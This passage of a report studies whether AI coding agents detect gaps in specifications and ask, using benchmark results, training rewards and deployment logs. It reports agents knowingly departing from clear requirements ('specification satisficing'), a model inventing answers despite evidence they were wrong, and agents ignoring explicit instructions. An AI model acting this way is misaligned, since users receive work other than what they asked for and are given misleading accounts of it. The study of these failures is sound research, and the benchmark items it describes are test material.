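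Newer agents still have this problem. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents read specifications and wrote automatic checks for them. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation in 18 to 35 percent of the 291 tasks and rejected a correct program in 15 to 27 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol caught violations in eight percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3 but also raised false alarms in eight points more, so a test that counted only violations would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look clearly better.

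Reviewing the criticisms may be worthwhile despite the false alarms. If a person takes five minutes to consider each of Claude Opus 4.7's 20 criticisms, they would spend 100 minutes to find 10 real flaws, or 10 minutes per flaw. The cost model above assumed that a missed flaw leads to two hours of discovery and rework, so the review would save a lot of time. It would still save time if only one of the 20 criticisms were correct.

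Many flaws cost much less than that, however. About a third of those in the space station requirements were breaches of a standard writing style and might never lead anyone to write the wrong code. The saving also depends on people still taking the model's criticisms seriously after dismissing several bad ones. A team that corrected every flaw the model found would still have about 20 of the 30 in its specification.

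## Whether agents notice flaws during the work and ask

An agent that misses a gap while reviewing a specification may still notice it later, when it opens the database or starts coding, and can then ask the person who set the task. In April 2026, leading agents rarely did this well enough to finish a task with several gaps. Newer models do much better when they know someone is there to answer. In everyday use, though, agents don't seem to ask very often, and they sometimes depart from clear requirements.

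### A test with planted gaps

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators plant 1,131 flaws in 300 sound tasks, usually three to five per task. Half the tasks are changes to a real codebase, and half are database queries that answer a question. Of the flaws, 42 percent are missing facts, such as how quick a stop must be in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36 percent are ambiguities, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. The other 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

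The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, an AI model that has the answers. If a question is about one of the gaps, the agent usually gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The annotators avoided gaps that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. For example, they ruled out a missing number of retries if the answer was three, because an experienced programmer would guess that.

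Two measures go into the score for asking:

precision = questions that hit a gap ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps found ÷ all gaps

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 14.5 percent, while an ordinary average would be 44 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80 percent.

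Here are the results for the software tasks, where a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

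The models did better on database tasks, finding 14 to 61 percent of the gaps and solving 5 to 39 percent of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that gaps in software tasks are harder to recognise because general engineering practice gives the models a plausible default for almost anything, whereas a business term such as "overcrowded", applied to a school, has no obvious definition.

The fall from 67–85 percent to 1–9 percent partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if models solved it at most 5 percent of the time without asking, so an agent that misses a gap is almost certain to fail. Real requests may contain far fewer such gaps.

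The test also requires an agent to find every gap in a task, which magnifies differences in recall. If an agent finds each gap with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

chance of finding every gap = recall ^ number of gaps

An agent can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in database tasks, which have about four each. This formula predicts that it would find all four in 14 percent of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts for 36 percent of tasks. It actually solved 39 percent. The formula fits the GPT models less well on database tasks, where they solved more than it predicts.

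Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions than any other model in the table, an average of 4.7 per software task, but only about 1.2 of them addressed a gap. The simulated human was stricter than most colleagues, because it rejected questions that were too broad and never filled more than one gap per answer. If asked "is there anything else I should know about refunds?", a real colleague might mention the bundles.

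### Results for newer models

A public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, includes 41 agents as of early December 2026. These scores combine software and database tasks, and they probably also count the best of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
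| GPT-5.4 | 10% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% |

If the formula above holds for Claude Fable 5.2, and its three attempts were independent, it would need to find about 79 percent of the gaps to solve 77 percent of the tasks. That would be a big improvement within a year. It also suggests that the earlier cost model's 35 percent detection rate may now be too low for a good agent that expects to ask questions. That rate is close to the April models' rate on software tasks.

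Some of the rise may not come from better judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent in the ranking but scored 24 percent in the original paper, so the test or the way researchers ran it may have changed. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers could have trained models on them or on similar ones. As on *SLR-Eval*, newer versions don't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32 percent, while GPT-5.5 scores 40 percent.

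An agent can be good at coding without being good at asking questions. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the tasks in a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. It scores 57 percent on HiL-Bench, whose software half comes from SWE-Bench Pro. The two tests used different agent software, and the HiL-Bench score includes database tasks, but those differences are unlikely to account for a 42-point gap.

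The agents also had an advantage over many agents used at work, because they were told that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when they couldn't find something out themselves. An agent told only to build a returns page has to judge whether an interruption would be welcome.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it inspect the tables, run queries or look up the organisation's business rules. It could still read each task and ask questions, but the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 percent.

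Most of the loss occurred when information was missing or ambiguous. A request to filter by "overall" rating seems complete until someone opens the table and finds seven similarly named columns, any of which could be the right one. The loss was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the task text.

This experiment used one model and one kind of task. The annotators also planted gaps meant to surface during exploration, so a reviewer reading an ordinary specification should find more than 11 percent of its flaws. Still, the result shows why a careful reading can miss a gap that becomes obvious an hour into the work. The *SLR-Eval* reviewers could at least read the existing code.

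The same problem affects an agent that receives a narrow subgoal and little else. Suppose a planner tells an agent to write a function that refunds "the price the customer paid for the item". If the agent sees only that instruction, it has no reason to object, but if it can open the shop's order records, it may find bundles of three items with a single price and realise that nobody has said how to divide it. Planners often give agents less context to keep them focused or to save money, which may remove the evidence that would have exposed a bad instruction.

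In *SWE-Clar*, agents did worse when they started coding and asked as they went than when they asked everything first. This is compatible with Trinh and colleagues' result if agents find the gaps by looking around rather than by writing code. An agent can open the tables, try a few queries and list the payment methods before it commits to a design. Trinh and colleagues took away all of these tools at once, so their experiment doesn't show how many gaps an agent would find by looking alone.

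Some gaps appear even later. Krentsel and colleagues describe someone who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. A good question might have prompted the thought earlier, but the agent can't discover an answer if the person hasn't formed a view. The simulated human in HiL-Bench, by contrast, has an answer ready for every gap.

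### Not noticing and guessing

An agent can fail to ask about a gap in the requirements because it never notices the gap, or because it notices and guesses anyway. The software may look the same in both cases, but an agent that misses gaps needs to get better at finding them, while one that guesses needs to ask about the gaps it has found.

The GPT models in the original test mostly failed to notice flaws. They asked fewer than two questions per software task and started work right away. In one database task, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for badges of any kind, apparently without noticing that it had changed the question.

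Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to recognise that it was stuck and submit an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the failures and found 20 database attempts in which Claude had pursued the wrong aim or made something up even though it could ask for help. In eight of them, it had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can notice a problem and still not ask about it.

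Another GPT-5.4 attempt is harder to classify. According to the business rules, the column "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but the model wrote a query that used it. The record of the model's actions doesn't show whether it overlooked the warning or read it and carried on.

### Departing from a clear requirement

Agents also notice what a requirement demands and then do something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In Wang and Zhang's definition, three things happen:

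1. The agent considers a choice that would meet the requirement.
2. It commits to another choice that does not.
3. It accepts that choice for a reason that doesn't follow from the task description.

One of their tasks concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. When some fields fail to convert, the user can supply new data for them. The task required fixing the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted. In its reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which would have been correct. It then chose to merge the new data with all of the original input, which could overwrite good fields, and described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

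Wang and Zhang asked two models, before they wrote any code, where they had decided to handle a requirement differently from the description. GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one case of satisficing in 61 of 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The examples in this table are invented, but the counts are from the study:

| Reason for the departure | Example from a refund system | Luna | DeepSeek |
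|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | "Store credit is a kind of refund" | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases will not arise | "Nobody will return something bought with a voucher" | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | "Most refunds will be correct to the penny" | 19 | 32 |
| The requirement conflicts with another | "Refunding postage clashes with the rule on fees, so leave it out" | 13 | 23 |

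These counts probably overstate the problem. The message invited the models to report departures, so they may have looked for something to report. The researchers also counted cases where a model was still undecided, and they didn't check whether each departure reached the finished code.

Satisficing produces implementation bugs, and a better specification might not prevent them, because the agent has already understood the requirement. The last row is a partial exception. When two requirements really conflict, the agent has found a flaw in the specification and should ask which one matters more.

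Asking agents to check their own work did little good, presumably because they had already accepted their reasons for departing from the task. Wang and Zhang got better results with a mild deception. Their tool, SATISFIX, poses as the maintainers of the task description and tells the agent that they are thinking of revising it, which gives the agent a reason to report its departures as advice. In a second message, the tool admits that the first did not come from the maintainers, apologises, and says that the task hasn't changed. The agent then has to reconsider each departure.

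Over four runs, this raised Luna's success rate on the 113 tasks from 44 to 50 percent. Nearly all of the gain came on the 61 tasks where Luna had reported satisficing. When the researchers asked directly, without the pretence, the success rate was no higher than without the tool, though they compared single runs, where the difference amounted to seven tasks. The 6-point gain removed about a tenth of Luna's failures. Satisficing may cause a larger share of them, since reconsidering doesn't always lead an agent to the right choice.

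### Training agents to ask

A user's answers can help an agent a lot. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that agents performed up to 74 percent better when they interacted with a user than when they worked alone. That gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 percent of tasks solved to 35 percent. They treat detecting a gap, asking a useful question and using the answer as separate skills, and an agent needs all three to benefit.

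Trinh and colleagues showed that training can improve the first two. They took Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, and rewarded it during practice tasks. A question that hit a gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, the sums work out like this:

| What the model does | Reward |
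|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 |
| Finds three gaps with five questions | 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45 |
| Finds all four gaps with 50 questions | 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 1 = −2.4 |

A question that finds a new gap earns 0.55 points here, 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for finding another quarter of the gaps. A model can therefore ask about five needless questions for each useful one before asking lowers its score. That ratio is reasonable if a missed flaw wastes two hours and a needless question wastes five minutes, as in the earlier cost model.

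After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned something more general than which facts database tasks tend to omit. But there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) also trains a model to ask about underspecified software tasks. Real users can't always answer a question, even a relevant one. A shop owner can say whether postage is refundable, but may not know which format the courier uses for delivery dates. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions related work that trains models to consider both whether a question is relevant and whether the user will be able to answer it.

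### Choosing questions that would change the program

Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, needs no training. It tests whether the answer to a question would change what the program does. Suppose the program must accept returns "within 30 days".

1. The model lists possible questions, and drops those that are irrelevant or that the requirement already answers. One that survives is whether the customer must post the parcel by day 30 or the warehouse must receive it by then.
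2. The model writes down two plausible answers, and then writes three programs for each.
3. It runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs, such as a parcel posted on day 29 that arrives on day 32.
4. If at least two of the three "posted" programs accept the parcel and at least two of the three "received" programs refuse it, the question stays on the list.
5. The model asks up to five of the remaining questions, one at a time, and uses each answer to decide whether the others still matter.

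An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates questions when programs written from the same requirement behave differently. Many of these questions are unnecessary because some of the differences are just bugs. Requiring two out of three programs to agree reduces the chance of mistaking a bug in one of them for an ambiguity.

Fang and colleagues tested all this on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a set of programming exercises from which people had deleted small pieces of information. Each deletion has one key question and one correct answer. The test also includes 80 complete exercises, where any question is unnecessary. These are averages for four models:

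| How the agent chose questions | Questions that matched a key question | Key questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decided for itself | 42% | 19% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA doubled the share of key questions asked compared with letting the model decide, but it still missed 62 percent of them. About the same proportion of its questions were useful, but because it asked many more, the user also had to answer more unnecessary ones. The check on program behaviour also removes some good questions. Without it, GPT-5-mini asked 39 percent of the key questions instead of 35, but a smaller share of its questions were useful.

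The exercises are short, so it is easy to run six versions of a program and compare the results. This would be much harder for a returns page that depends on a warehouse system and a courier. CONTRA also draws its questions from the written requirement alone, so it would probably miss gaps that appear only when an agent looks at the data. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) introduces a test in which agents must turn vague requests for work on whole projects into clear requirements. That would be a more realistic trial for a method like CONTRA.

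### How often deployed agents ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs between January and September 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. The rate of asking stayed fairly stable over the period, even as models improved.

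We can't conclude that agents should have asked 15 times as often, because many objections were about ordinary bugs and many prompts, such as "commit this", leave nothing to clarify. When users wanted code written or restructured, agents asked in 6.8 percent of turns. Nobody has measured how many of the turns without a question contained a gap worth asking about.

Anthropic's own data are more favourable. In half a million sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. Baumann and colleagues note that their rate is much lower than Anthropic's. The developers they studied chose to publish their logs and may be unusually experienced, while Anthropic's data cover Claude Code users in general.

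Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that 13 percent also applied to the open-source sessions, Claude Code would have stopped to clarify a request about once in every 250 turns. Offering a choice between approaches can also resolve an ambiguity, so the true rate of questions that clear up a request is probably higher.

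*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Some of the sessions came from an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data. The agent had misread the developer's intentions in 27 percent of the episodes, and in 44 percent of those the request had left out something important. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more results as the user scrolled.

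Together these figures imply that a gap in the request led to a misreading in about 12 percent of the episodes, while the agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 percent. Both numbers are rough, because the AI model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72 percent of the time. They also leave out wrong guesses that the developer never noticed, which may be the most harmful. Among the mistakes that developers caught, agents seem to have ignored clear instructions more often than they guessed wrong about unclear ones. Some of the ignored instructions were requests to stop asking for confirmation.
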